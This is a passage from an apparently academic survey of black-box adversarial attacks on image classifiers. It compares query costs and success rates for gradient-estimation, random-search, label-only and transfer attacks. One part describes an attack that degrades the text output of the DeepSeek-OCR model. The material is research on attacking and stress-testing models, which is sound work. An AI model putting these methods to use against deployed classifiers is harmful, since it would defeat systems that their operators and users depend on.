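Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny (2017), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, prove the standard result for random directions. They assume that the function is convex and that its gradient changes no faster than a constant L. If the function has d variables and D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum, the average error over k steps is at most 4(d + 4)LD²/k, plus a term that vanishes as the probe step shrinks. Ordinary gradient descent has a bound of the same form without the factor d + 4. They find that gradient-free methods generally need at most about d times as many steps as gradient-based methods.

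Attack losses are not convex, so Saeed Ghadimi and Guanghui Lan's *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (2013), which does not assume convexity, is more relevant to them. It still assumes a limit on how fast the gradient changes. Without convexity, its method is guaranteed only to find a point where the gradient is nearly zero. The number of queries needed to bring the gradient's expected length below ε is proportional to d, growing as d/ε² when the function's values are exact and as d/ε⁴ when they are noisy.

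John Duchi and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization*, show that no algorithm can remove the factor of d in one important setting. They study convex functions whose values contain randomness, with an algorithm that can evaluate the function at two points for each random draw. After a fixed number of steps, its error is at most about √d times that of a gradient method. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, matching the gradient method's accuracy takes about d times as many steps. They also prove that no algorithm with the same access can do better on every such function, apart from constant or logarithmic factors. A classifier that always returns the same scores for the same image is an easier target than these random functions, so the lower bound does not apply directly to attacks.

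Noise makes the choice of probe step matter as well. Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, bound the squared error of an estimate from K random directions. When K is large, their bound is approximately

d × (σ² + 4L₀²h²(d + 1)) / (K × h²) + L₁²h²d

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in one function value, L₀ is the fastest rate at which the function can change, and L₁ is the fastest rate at which its gradient can change. A small probe step h magnifies the noise, since the bound divides σ² by h², while a large h adds error through the last term, because the estimate then describes a blurred version of the function. Both problems get worse as the dimension d increases. Without noise, the first term grows with d², faster than the exact formula for a linear function, because the bound allows for the steepest possible change along every direction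 at once.

None of these results includes the number of parameters in the model. Extra weights leave d unchanged and can affect the number of queries only indirectly, by making the scores curve more sharply or by moving the decision boundary. The role of model size is easy to confuse because researchers also use zeroth-order optimisation to train models, and d is then the number of weights being adjusted.

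The theorems apply only loosely to ZOO because they assume that the gradient changes smoothly, and ZOO's hinge loss has a kink exactly where the label changes.

### When the effective dimension is low

The factor d comes from assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. A random step overshoots in proportion to the sum of the curvatures over all directions, while the largest single curvature limits a white-box step. The relevant number is therefore

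r = (sum of the curvatures in all directions) / (largest curvature)

If curvature is equal in every direction, r equals d. If instead 100 directions of the Inception-v3 input have curvature L and the others have L/1,000, r is about 368. With one random direction per step, matching a white-box step then takes at most 2 × (r + 2), or 740, queries, compared with 536,410 when curvature is equal. The attacker needs to know that a larger step is safe, but not which 100 directions have the higher curvature.

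*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Sadhika Malladi and colleagues, 2023) proves a convergence result of this kind, with r in place of d, to explain why random directions can train very large models. Qiu and colleagues used Malladi's method to bring a language model with 13 billion weights to 91% accuracy on a sentiment task within 10,000 forward passes. This would be very hard to explain if the number of queries needed always rose with the full number of variables.

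An attack does not always get this saving. The squared distance in ZOO's objective has curvature 2 in every direction, which pushes r up towards d unless the rest of the loss curves much more strongly in a few directions. Attacks avoid this problem if they enforce a fixed limit on the perturbation and leave the distance out of the objective.

An attacker can also lower the dimension directly, as ZOO does with its coarse grid. A full gradient on the 32-by-32 grid takes 6,144 queries, 87 times fewer than on the whole image.

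### AutoZOOM, NES and bandit priors

AutoZOOM, by Tu and colleagues, combines a smaller search space with random directions. Until the attack first succeeds, it measures one direction per update using a one-sided difference, so each update takes two queries instead of ZOO's 256. After the first success, it averages more directions, because reducing distortion while keeping the image misclassified requires a better estimate. To shrink the search space, AutoZOOM uses either image resizing or an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The attacker trains the autoencoder in advance on other images, then uses its decoder to turn a short list of numbers into a full-sized perturbation.

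Tu and colleagues found that AutoZOOM cut the average number of queries by at least 93% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, ZOO needed about 2.2 million queries on average to reach its first success, while AutoZOOM needed about 13,500 with the autoencoder and 14,200 with resizing. The success rate rose from 76% to 100%. Most of the reduction in queries must come from the new way of estimating and updating, since the autoencoder needed only 5% fewer queries than resizing.

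The calculation above, in which coordinates and random directions needed the same number of queries, assumed ideal step sizes, and ZOO's are far from ideal. With the step size of 0.002 that Chen and colleagues used on Inception-v3, Adam moves a coordinate by about 0.002 per visit. Moving all 3,072 numbers in the grid by 0.02 therefore takes about ten visits to each, or 61,000 queries, even if every estimated slope has the right sign. AutoZOOM can move all of them after two queries. Many of those moves will be wrong, but AutoZOOM can take thousands of such steps with the queries ZOO needs to visit each number ten times.

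Natural evolution strategies, or NES, arrive at random directions by another route. The method replaces the loss at the image with the average loss over a cloud of nearby images, x + h·u for random u. This average has a gradient that the attacker can compute from function values alone:

gradient of the average = E[ f(x + h·u) × u ] / h

Pairing each u with its opposite, −u, gives the same two-sided formula as before. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes NES as finite differences on a random Gaussian basis. After each estimate, the paper's attack takes a step with momentum, which carries over part of the earlier steps, and then cuts the perturbation back to the permitted size.

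The estimate can be analysed as a random projection of the gradient. Standard results on how such projections concentrate partly explain the intuition that dimension does not matter. A few dozen slopes along random directions are enough to estimate the length of the gradient quite accurately, however many dimensions it has. With 25 directions, the estimate of the squared length has a typical error of 28%. Finding where the gradient points is much harder, and the number of random directions needed grows with the number of dimensions, d.

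In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, Ilyas and colleagues succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. At 50 queries per step, that is 231 steps, each using 25 random directions to estimate the gradient. A single estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 0.01. If the gradient stayed the same, averaging all 5,775 directions would raise the cosine to about 0.15. That can be enough because the limit lets every pixel value change by up to 0.05.

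An earlier version of the work, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), reports needing two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than previous methods. The bagel run used 443 times the NES median, which is consistent with that range. Part of the reduction comes from accepting a more heavily altered image. ZOO looks for the smallest L2 distortion and keeps reducing it after the first success, whereas NES stops as soon as it finds an example within its limit. That limit permits an L2 norm of up to 25.9, compared with 3.4 for the finished bagel.

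*Prior Convictions* shows that the ordinary least-squares estimate of a gradient, which is essentially what NES computes, is in a certain sense the best possible for an attacker who knows nothing in advance. Reducing the number of queries further therefore requires prior information, and the paper identifies two kinds. First, the gradient changes little between successive steps, so the last estimate is a good starting guess for the next. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so the attacker can treat a tile of pixels as one variable. The gradient of a substitute model can serve as another prior.

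The paper's attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient and updates it with a method from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the reward of each choice they make. At each step, the attack nudges the estimate in a random direction and in the opposite one, queries the model once for each, and shifts the estimate towards whichever raised the classifier's loss more. It then moves the image along the updated estimate. Two queries per step are enough because the estimate carries over from step to step. With the tile prior, the nudges also vary over far fewer dimensions.

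*Prior Convictions* reports a two- to six-fold improvement in success rate and query efficiency. In its untargeted test on Inception-v3, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, NES failed on 22.2% of the images and averaged 1,735 queries on the rest. The bandit attack with both priors failed on 4.6% and averaged 1,117. These averages understate the saving because they exclude failures, so the bandit attack's average includes difficult images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack averaged 703 queries, about 2.5 times fewer than NES. Random-search attacks such as Square Attack later reduced query counts further without estimating a gradient.

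### Reusing old queries

The 2018 attacks discard each function value after one step, apart from what survives in momentum or in a running guess. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZoAR, a method that stores these values and reuses them. Reusing old data is common in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and favours those that earn more reward. The paper shows that the usual one-sided estimate with Gaussian directions matches REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning rule, with f(x) as the baseline, a number subtracted from every reward to reduce noise. ZoAR also uses a better baseline.

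The baseline matters because a one-sided difference includes the effect of curvature as well as slope. Suppose the loss is 2.0 at the current image and two probes return 2.35 and 2.25. Subtracting 2.0 leaves 0.35 and 0.25. If curvature raises the loss by about 0.3 wherever the attacker probes, most of each difference carries no information about direction, but the formula still multiplies it by a random u and adds the result to the estimate. ZoAR instead subtracts the average of recent probe values. With an average of 2.3, the differences become 0.05 and −0.05, which removes the common offset. A two-sided difference also removes it, but takes two queries per direction.

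ZoAR reuses earlier queries by storing them in a buffer. With K new queries per step, it computes each estimate from the last N batches, or N × K values in all. This lowers the variance, but the older values describe the loss around earlier images, so the estimate becomes biased as the image moves away from them. In the error bound that Qiu and colleagues derive for ZoAR, the variance term falls with N × K while the bias grows with N, the step size and d, so a larger N helps only as long as the steps are small.

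The test used a two-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, with two queries per step and a memory of six batches. The table gives the average number of iterations before the attack succeeded, over five runs. ZO-AdaMM is an Adam-style update rule, and R-AdaZO refines it and already suppresses some of the noise.

| Update rule | Plain estimate | Averaged baseline only | Baseline and reuse | Overall speed-up |
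|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-AdaMM | 6,530 | 3,260 | 1,100 | 5.92-fold |
| R-AdaZO | 2,330 | 1,240 | 856 | 2.72-fold |

The 5.92-fold speedup was measured with the weaker update rule. Switching the plain method to R-AdaZO makes it 2.8 times faster, and ZoAR's remaining gain is less than half as large. The figures also count iterations instead of queries. At two queries per iteration, ZoAR's 1,100 iterations take 2,200 queries. The plain method's 6,530 iterations take 13,060, or 19,590 if it uses a third query for f(x) each time, as its formula requires. ZoAR therefore reduces queries by a factor of about six to nine. The comparison gives no perturbation sizes, so it does not show whether the faster attack produced equally subtle images.

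ZoVH, the method in Qiu and colleagues' 2026 paper, also estimates curvature from the stored values. ZOO's Newton version does this for one pixel at a time, which leaves out how changing one pixel affects the slope at another. Estimating a complete table of these interactions by finite differences would take a number of queries proportional to d², and Inception-v3 has about 72 billion pairs of inputs. ZoVH instead builds a rough table from the few random directions it has already measured, and uses it to adjust the step without extra queries. This table is noisy, and the bound on its squared error grows with d³ even when there is no noise in the scores.

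On a two-layer MNIST network, with three queries per step, the plain method needed an average of 1,629 iterations over ten runs. ZoAR needed 538 and ZoVH needed 403, which is about a quarter as many as the plain method and 25% fewer than ZoAR. Qiu and colleagues state that reusing queries improves the constants in their convergence guarantee but doesn't change its growth rate.

The attack experiments for ZoAR and ZoVH used small networks and images of 784 pixels, whereas AutoZOOM, NES and the bandit attack saved queries on Inception-v3. ZoAR and ZoVH also usually converged faster on larger problems, such as artificial test functions with 10,000 variables and the training of language models. Those tests do not show how many queries either method would save in attacking a large image classifier. The bias from old queries and the error in the curvature both have bounds that worsen with d, so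 the MNIST ratios may not carry over to larger images.

### A fixed budget on a large input

Sun and colleagues applied random directions to a much larger input. Their target, DeepSeek-OCR, converts an image of a page into text. It gives no scores, so they constructed one by comparing the text from the altered page with the text of the unaltered page. The similarity is twice the total length of the matching passages, divided by the combined length of the two texts. For example, "Total: 100" and "Total: 700" have ten characters each and nine in common, so their similarity is 18/20 = 0.9. In the untargeted attack, they tried to reduce the similarity to 0.05 or less.

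Each iteration uses eight queries to measure four directions and a ninth to check the result. Twenty iterations and one initial query add up to at most 181 queries per page, whatever the page's resolution. In a pilot with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the attack reached the threshold on none of nine pages. It came close on a separate demonstration page, where the model fell into a loop, its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, and the similarity dropped to 0.057. The attempts to make the model return chosen text failed.

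The budget allows 80 random directions per page. A colour page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than 3.1 million numbers, so 80 directions would capture about 0.0025% of the gradient's squared length even if the loss were linear. Other features of the experiment may also have contributed to the failures. The service stores every image as a JPEG file, which can erase a small probe, and the text often stays the same when the image changes slightly. Adam's learning rate was 0.03 and the limit on the change to each pixel was 0.031, so the first step, based on only four directions, could use up nearly the whole allowance. The pilot had no matched comparison that could separate these causes. Sun and colleagues list as a limitation that the method is "query-intensive despite its dimension-independent per-step cost".

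## Attacks by random search and attacks that see only the label

ZOO, NES and the bandit attack all use queries to estimate which way to move the image. Random search makes a random change without estimating a direction, queries the model once and keeps the change if the loss has fallen. Label-only attacks have even less information, because the model returns no score from which to compute a loss. Both kinds of attack now succeed with far fewer queries than ZOO used, although part of the difference comes from what each paper counts.

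### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) adapted random search, which dates from 1963, to images. Under an L-infinity limit, the attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour by the full limit. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, moves all the square's pixels to either the upper or the lower limit, chosen at random. One query gives the new loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. If the loss has fallen, say from 2.1 to 1.9, the attack keeps the square. Otherwise it restores the previous image and tries another square. It stops when the loss drops below zero, because the model's label is then wrong.

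The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. The first ones cover 5% of the image, and with a budget of 10,000 queries the attack halves their area eight times. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the side of the square falls from 50 pixels to 3.

Square Attack tries a move and checks only whether the loss fell, so it doesn't need to estimate a slope. ZOO does estimate one. It moves a pixel by 0.0001, divides the tiny difference in loss by 0.0002, and uses the result to choose a move it has not yet tried. Rounding in the scores matters much less for Square Attack because its moves are far larger, changing a pixel by up to 0.1 when the limit is 0.05.

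Square Attack is also less affected by misleading gradients. Some defended networks have gradients that give little help near the original image even though adversarial examples lie close by, a problem called gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked one such MNIST network with an L2 limit of 2.5. A white-box gradient attack with 100 random restarts left 36.0% of the images correctly classified, the bandit attack left 32.4%, and a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. Square Attack still needs scores that respond to changes of this size, because it rejects any square that leaves the loss exactly the same.

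The query bound for random search also contains the factor d. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, on a smooth loss, a variant of their attack that chooses a separate sign for every pixel in the square eventually reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero. With the paper's constants, the bound on the number of queries is proportional to d if the squares cover a fixed share of the image. The proof does not extend to the attack itself, which uses one sign per colour. If the slopes alternate like a checkerboard, they cancel over any 2-by-2 square, so a proposal of that size has no first-order effect on the loss.

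In practice the attack needs few queries because its proposals suit image networks. These networks apply small square filters across the image, and a solid square covers more whole filter positions than any other shape with the same number of pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with a limit of 0.05. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Gathering the pixels into a square reduced the average to 153, and giving each colour in the square a single sign reduced it to 73. The bandit attack averaged 727 queries on the same network, so random search needed fewer even with scattered pixels.

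### Square Attack against gradient estimation

The comparison with the bandit attack is properly matched because both attacks ran on the same networks with 1,000 ImageNet images, an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries per image. The query counts cover only successful untargeted attacks.

| Network | Bandit attack: failures | Bandit attack: mean / median queries | Square Attack: failures | Square Attack: mean / median queries |
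|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 3.4% | 957 / 218 | 0.3% | 197 / 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 727 / 136 | 0.0% | 73 / 11 |
| VGG-16 | 2.0% | 394 / 36 | 0.0% | 31 / 1 |

Square Attack needed between 5 and 13 times fewer queries on average and failed less often. Its median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. The bandit attack does better here than in *Prior Convictions*. Before running it, Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected its code, which had left out a step in preparing the images when it selected which ones to attack.

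The attack needs many more queries when the limit is tighter. On ResNet-50, the mean rose from 73 queries at a limit of 0.05 to 652 at 4/255 (about 0.016).

The advantage is also smaller under the L2 norm. With an L2 limit of 5, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on 7.1% of images, while the bandit attack averaged 1,486 and failed on 9.8%. On the images where Square Attack and two rival attacks all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries. Much of its 1,100 average therefore comes from difficult images on which only some attacks succeed.

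Targeted attacks take thousands of queries even when the attacker can see the model's scores. On Inception-v3, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and a cap of 100,000 queries, Square Attack always succeeded and averaged 4,584 queries. The bandit attack averaged 25,341 and failed 7.5% of the time. Under the L2 limit, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of targeted attempts, compared with 24.5% for the bandit attack.

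### Walking along the decision boundary

An attacker who sees only labels cannot start at the original image. After a small change to a clear photograph of a cat, the model nearly always still returns "cat", so the attacker can't tell which direction is better. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, where a small change can alter them.

The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), therefore starts on the far side of the boundary. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the model does not give the original label, and a targeted attack starts from any image that the model already assigns to the target class.

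Each step takes one or two queries. The attack first moves sideways in a random direction, staying at the same distance from the original image, and queries the model. If the label is still wrong, it moves slightly closer to the original and queries again. It keeps the new image if the label is wrong there too, and otherwise stays where it was. If each successful step shortens the distance by 1%, an image that starts at an L2 distance of 40 needs about 367 successful steps to reach a distance of 1, plus the failed ones.

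The attack adjusts the length of both moves. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways move, about half of these moves should leave the input misclassified. When far fewer do, the attack shortens them, and when half or more do, it lengthens them. It uses the success rate of the inward move to adjust its length in the same way, and it has converged when that length shrinks to zero.

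Given enough queries, the resulting changes are about as small as those made by white-box attacks. On Inception-v3, Brendel and colleagues measured a median squared change per pixel value of 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ for DeepFool, another white-box attack.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards its failed moves, although each one shows which side of the boundary a point is on. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses that information to estimate the direction of the boundary. It also starts from a misclassified image, then repeats three operations.

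The attack begins with a binary search for the boundary. It queries the midpoint between the misclassified image and the original, keeps the half that contains the change of label, and repeats. For the L2 norm, the search stops when the remaining interval is less than d^(−3/2) of the line between the two images, which takes about 1.5 × log₂ d queries.

The attack then estimates which direction leads away from the original label. It draws B random directions u of length 1, moves a very small distance δ along each, and records φ = +1 if the label is still wrong and φ = −1 if the original label returns. The estimate is

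v = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δ·uₖ) × uₖ

Suppose an image has two pixels and the wrong label lies directly to the right of the boundary. The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) return +1, while (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6) return −1. Multiplying each direction by its answer and averaging gives (0.7, −0.1), which points almost directly to the right. In practice the binary search ends slightly inside the misclassified region, so +1 is more common than −1. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average answer from each φ.

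Finally, the attack steps along v. In iteration t, it first tries a step whose length is the current distance from the original, divided by √t. It halves the step until the label at the new point is wrong, then starts the next iteration with another binary search towards the original.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so the binary search takes 26 queries. The number of random directions is 100√t, and the step takes at least one query. The total for iteration t is therefore at least

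26 + 100√t + 1

The attack uses 127 queries in the first iteration, 227 in the fourth and 527 in the twenty-fifth. A budget of 1,000 queries covers about 5 iterations, 5,000 covers 16, and 20,000 covers 42. Most of the queries are used to estimate the direction.

Labels alone give a good estimate of the true direction. For a point exactly on a flat boundary, the expected alignment between v and the true direction is about √(2B/πd). Exact slopes along the same random directions would give √(B/d), which is only 25% higher, so an attacker with labels can match it by using 1.57 times as many directions. The attacker is hindered more by having to start far from the original image and find the boundary again in every iteration.

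The method also depends on very fine control of the input. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright set δ to the current distance divided by d. At a distance of 10, this δ changes a typical pixel value by less than a millionth, a change that rounding would remove in an ordinary image file.

Their tests gave each attack the same budget and measured the median distance from the original image. These are the results on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images, using the L2 norm:

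| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack with 20,000. With 20,000 queries, its untargeted attack made a typical change of about half a brightness level. The change in the targeted attack was 13 times larger, partly because a targeted attack starts from a photograph of something else. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that it may also get stuck near a poor starting point.

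### Label-only results from 2026

Recent label-only attacks put more effort into choosing the starting direction. Under an L-infinity limit, they usually consider only directions that raise or lower each pixel by the same amount. The attacker then has to find a pattern of plus and minus signs that reaches the decision boundary within the limit.

DPAttack, introduced in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has one of the strongest untargeted results. It chooses a starting pattern of signs without querying the model. To do this, it divides the image into small blocks, measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies between blocks, generates random noise with the same profile, and takes the signs of that noise. On ResNet-50, the decision boundary in this direction was 0.078 away on average, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian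 noise. The attack then flips the signs of groups of pixels, starting with large groups, and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. The groups follow the runs of equal signs in the starting pattern, so the attack searches over thousands of units instead of 150,528 separate values.

With an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and a cap of 1,000 queries, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 97.5% of 200 ImageNet images. Successful attacks used a median of 36 queries, about 15 of them to choose the block size. ADBA, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, succeeded on 93.5% of images with a median of 97 queries. With a cap of 3,000, DPAttack succeeded on every image and averaged 180 queries.

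Square Attack averaged 73 queries on the same architecture with the same limit. The comparison is only approximate because the images and caps were different, but it suggests that attacks need two or three times as many queries when they see labels instead of scores. Untargeted attacks at this limit no longer show the contrast that Dashtbani and colleagues draw between dozens of queries for score-based attacks and thousands for label-only ones.

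Liu and colleagues also report a much weaker result for HopSkipJump, which succeeded on only 21% of images with 5,000 queries. In Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's tests on a ResNet-50, the median L-infinity distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so more than half of the images were well within 0.05. Different settings may explain the conflict, which makes DPAttack's lead over HopSkipJump uncertain but does not affect DPAttack's own success rate.

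DPAttack was less successful against other models. With 1,000 queries and the same limit, it fooled a large CLIP model, which matches images to text descriptions, on 78.5% of images. Its success rate against networks trained on adversarial examples was lower still, at 48.5% on ImageNet and 21.0% on CIFAR-10 within 1,000 queries.

Targeted label-only attacks remain much harder. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a photograph of the target class and randomly rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to it. It then subtracts the original image, keeps only the signs of the differences, and uses one query to test whether moving in that direction produces the target label. If not, it tries a new random alteration of the photograph. On ImageNet, when the researchers scanned the whole line in each direction, 10.1% of directions based on target-class photographs reached the target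 label, compared with 0.5% of those based on photographs of other classes. Once GuidedRay finds a working direction, it flips blocks of signs to reduce the distance needed to reach the target label.

The table gives Yuan and colleagues' results for 1,000 images per dataset, a budget of 5,000 queries and one target-class photograph.

| Target model | L-infinity limit | GuidedRay success | HopSkipJump success |
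|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 81.0% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 30.4% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples | 0.03 | 5.7% | 1.2% |

GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4% when it could choose from 30 photographs of the target class. But its limit of 0.2 allows each value to change by up to 51 of the 255 brightness levels, four times as much as Square Attack's limit of 0.05. Square Attack, which uses scores, reached its target on more than half of the images within 2,859 queries. The networks differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that scores still help a targeted attacker a great deal.

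### Comparing these attacks with ZOO

Score-based papers usually fix the perturbation limit and count queries until the first success. The older label-only papers fix the number of queries and measure the remaining perturbation. ZOO runs for a set number of updates, accepts success at any distortion and keeps reducing the distortion afterwards, so it fits neither pattern.

Median distances can be roughly compared with query counts at a fixed distance limit. HopSkipJump's median L2 distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 2.30 after 5,000, so it would fool half of the images within a limit of 5 at some point between those budgets. Square Attack, with the same limit on ResNet-50, needed a median of 170 queries and succeeded on 99.3% of images. Assuming that the two sets of images were equally difficult, the 2019 attack that used only labels therefore needed between 6 and 29 times as many queries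 as the one that used scores.

HopSkipJump and ZOO both try to minimise the L2 norm, so their untargeted results can stand side by side, though no one ran them on the same networks and images:

| Dataset | ZOO: queries at the limit | ZOO: mean L2 | HopSkipJump: median L2 at 5,000 queries | HopSkipJump: median L2 at 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 768,000 for each c | 1.496 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
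| CIFAR-10 | 256,000 for each c | 0.200 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | 384,000 | 1.199 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, ZOO attacked Inception-v3, whose input has 1.8 times as many values as that of the model HopSkipJump attacked. After adjusting for input size, ZOO changed a typical value by 0.59 of a brightness level and HopSkipJump by 0.55. A few difficult images can also raise ZOO's means more than HopSkipJump's medians. Even so, HopSkipJump saw only labels and made changes of about the same size with a small fraction of ZOO's maximum number of queries. ZOO's high number of queries was therefore largely due to its algorithm rather than a lack of information.

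On Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 197 queries, about 1,900 times fewer than ZOO's limit of 384,000. This is the most favourable comparison for Square Attack but also the least fair, because its L-infinity limit of 0.05 allows an L2 change of up to 25.9. Andriushchenko and colleagues left ZOO out of their tests because attacks that minimise distortion need many more queries.

The L2 version of Square Attack is a closer match to ZOO. It succeeded on 92.9% of images with a mean of 1,100 queries, while ZOO succeeded on 88.9%. ZOO's query limit was 349 times that mean, but Square Attack was allowed an L2 change of 5, about four times ZOO's average. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the square of the permitted change, as it would be on a linear loss, the larger change accounts for a factor of about 17. Some of the remaining factor of about 20 must come from the queries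 ZOO made after its first success.

ZOO used 349 times as many queries as Square Attack but took only about 36 times as long, because it ran them in batches. Square Attack needs the result of each query before it proposes the next square, so it cannot batch its queries on a single image. At 30 milliseconds per query, its 1,100 queries take 33 seconds, while ZOO's batched run took about 20 minutes. HopSkipJump can send the queries for each direction estimate as one batch, but its binary searches have to run one query at a time.

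## Attacks transferred from a substitute model

ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump search for adversarial examples by querying the target model, so each example needs a new set of queries. A transfer attack searches on a substitute model instead and sends the target only the finished input. This can work because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes.

The attacker can use a ready-made network from a public library as the substitute, which requires no queries to the target, or train one to imitate the target. A common training method, Jacobian augmentation, starts with a small set of seed images labelled by the target. The attacker trains the substitute on them, then adds a copy of each image with its pixels shifted slightly in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for its label. The target labels the copies, and the attacker trains the substitute again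 on the full set, which doubles in size each round.

Once the substitute is ready, the attacker can run any white-box attack on it. An example that barely fools the substitute may fail on the target, so attackers usually require a margin. In their transfer tests, Chen and colleagues set κ, the margin in the Carlini-Wagner loss, to 20 instead of zero. In a targeted attack, the loss then keeps falling until the substitute assigns the target class a probability e²⁰ (about 485 million) times that of the next most likely class.

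### ZOO against a substitute in 2017

Chen and colleagues trained substitutes for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, starting with 150 images and running five rounds of augmentation. Each round doubled the number of images, so each substitute needed at most 4,800 queries to the target network. They attacked the substitutes with Carlini and Wagner's method and with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step. The table gives success rates against the target networks, with mean L2 distortion where they reported it.

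| Test | ZOO with Adam | Substitute, Carlini-Wagner | Substitute, fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100%, 1.50 | 33.3%, 3.61 | 40.6% |
| MNIST, targeted | 98.9%, 1.99 | 26.74%, 5.27 | 7.48% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%, 0.20 | 25.3%, 2.97 | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 96.8%, 0.40 | 5.3%, 5.74 | 11.48% |

ZOO did better than the substitute-model attacks in every comparison and made much smaller changes. The substitute-model attack that came closest reached 76.1%, and it could change each pixel value by up to 0.4, or 102 of the 255 brightness levels.

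The baseline was weak, though. The augmented images are all small variations on the same 150 seeds, whereas the MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so the substitute could learn little about how the target classifies other images. The test favoured the substitute in one respect, because the two models had the same architecture. Chen and colleagues note that a mismatch would make the results worse.

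Chen and colleagues ran no substitute attack on Inception-v3, judging that a large enough substitute would need a tremendous amount of augmentation. That is a fair objection to training a substitute on the target's answers, but it doesn't apply to a ready-made ImageNet network, which most later work uses. They expected such transfers to succeed less often than white-box attacks, especially when targeted, but did not measure this.

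### When a substitute pays for itself

Let S be the one-off cost of the substitute, a the cost of each attempt made with it, and b the cost of attacking the target directly. The two approaches cost the same after

n = S / (b − a) attempts

For targeted attacks on MNIST, training the substitute took 6.16 minutes. Each Carlini-Wagner attempt then took 0.80 minutes, compared with 1.62 for ZOO. The substitute therefore saves 0.82 minutes per attempt and makes up its training time after 6.16 / 0.82 = 7.5 attempts, so it is quicker overall from the eighth. On CIFAR-10, training took 7.81 minutes and each attempt took 0.49 minutes, compared with 3.95 for ZOO, so the substitute is quicker overall from the third attempt.

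Not every attempt produces an adversarial example, so the time per attempt has to be divided by the success rate. On MNIST, this gives 1.64 minutes per successful example for ZOO and 2.99 for the substitute, so the substitute never catches up. The same happens with targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 test, the substitute takes 1.86 minutes per success and ZOO takes 3.43, so the substitute becomes quicker overall at the fifth success. These comparisons assume that an attacker who fails on one image can move on to another. If the attacker needs one particular image, repeating the same transfer attack may never work.

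Counting queries gives a very different answer. Training the substitute takes 4,800 queries, and each attempt then takes one, or about four per success at the 26.74% rate. ZOO's limit on MNIST was 768,000 queries for each value of c, so a substitute could make up for its training queries with one image. HopSkipJump, with a budget of 5,000 queries per image, would also use more on its first image than the substitute needs for training. Compared with a direct attack that needs only 200 queries per example, the substitute would start to save queries at about the 25th success. If the substitute is a public network, S is zero in queries, and the attacker queries the target only to submit the adversarial examples.

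### Ready-made substitutes in recent benchmarks

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison, covering more than a hundred transfer attacks, in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. For most of the untargeted tests, they used a ResNet-50 to make adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 (about 0.063), then tried them on other networks. ViT, in the last column, is a vision transformer, a very different design from the other three.

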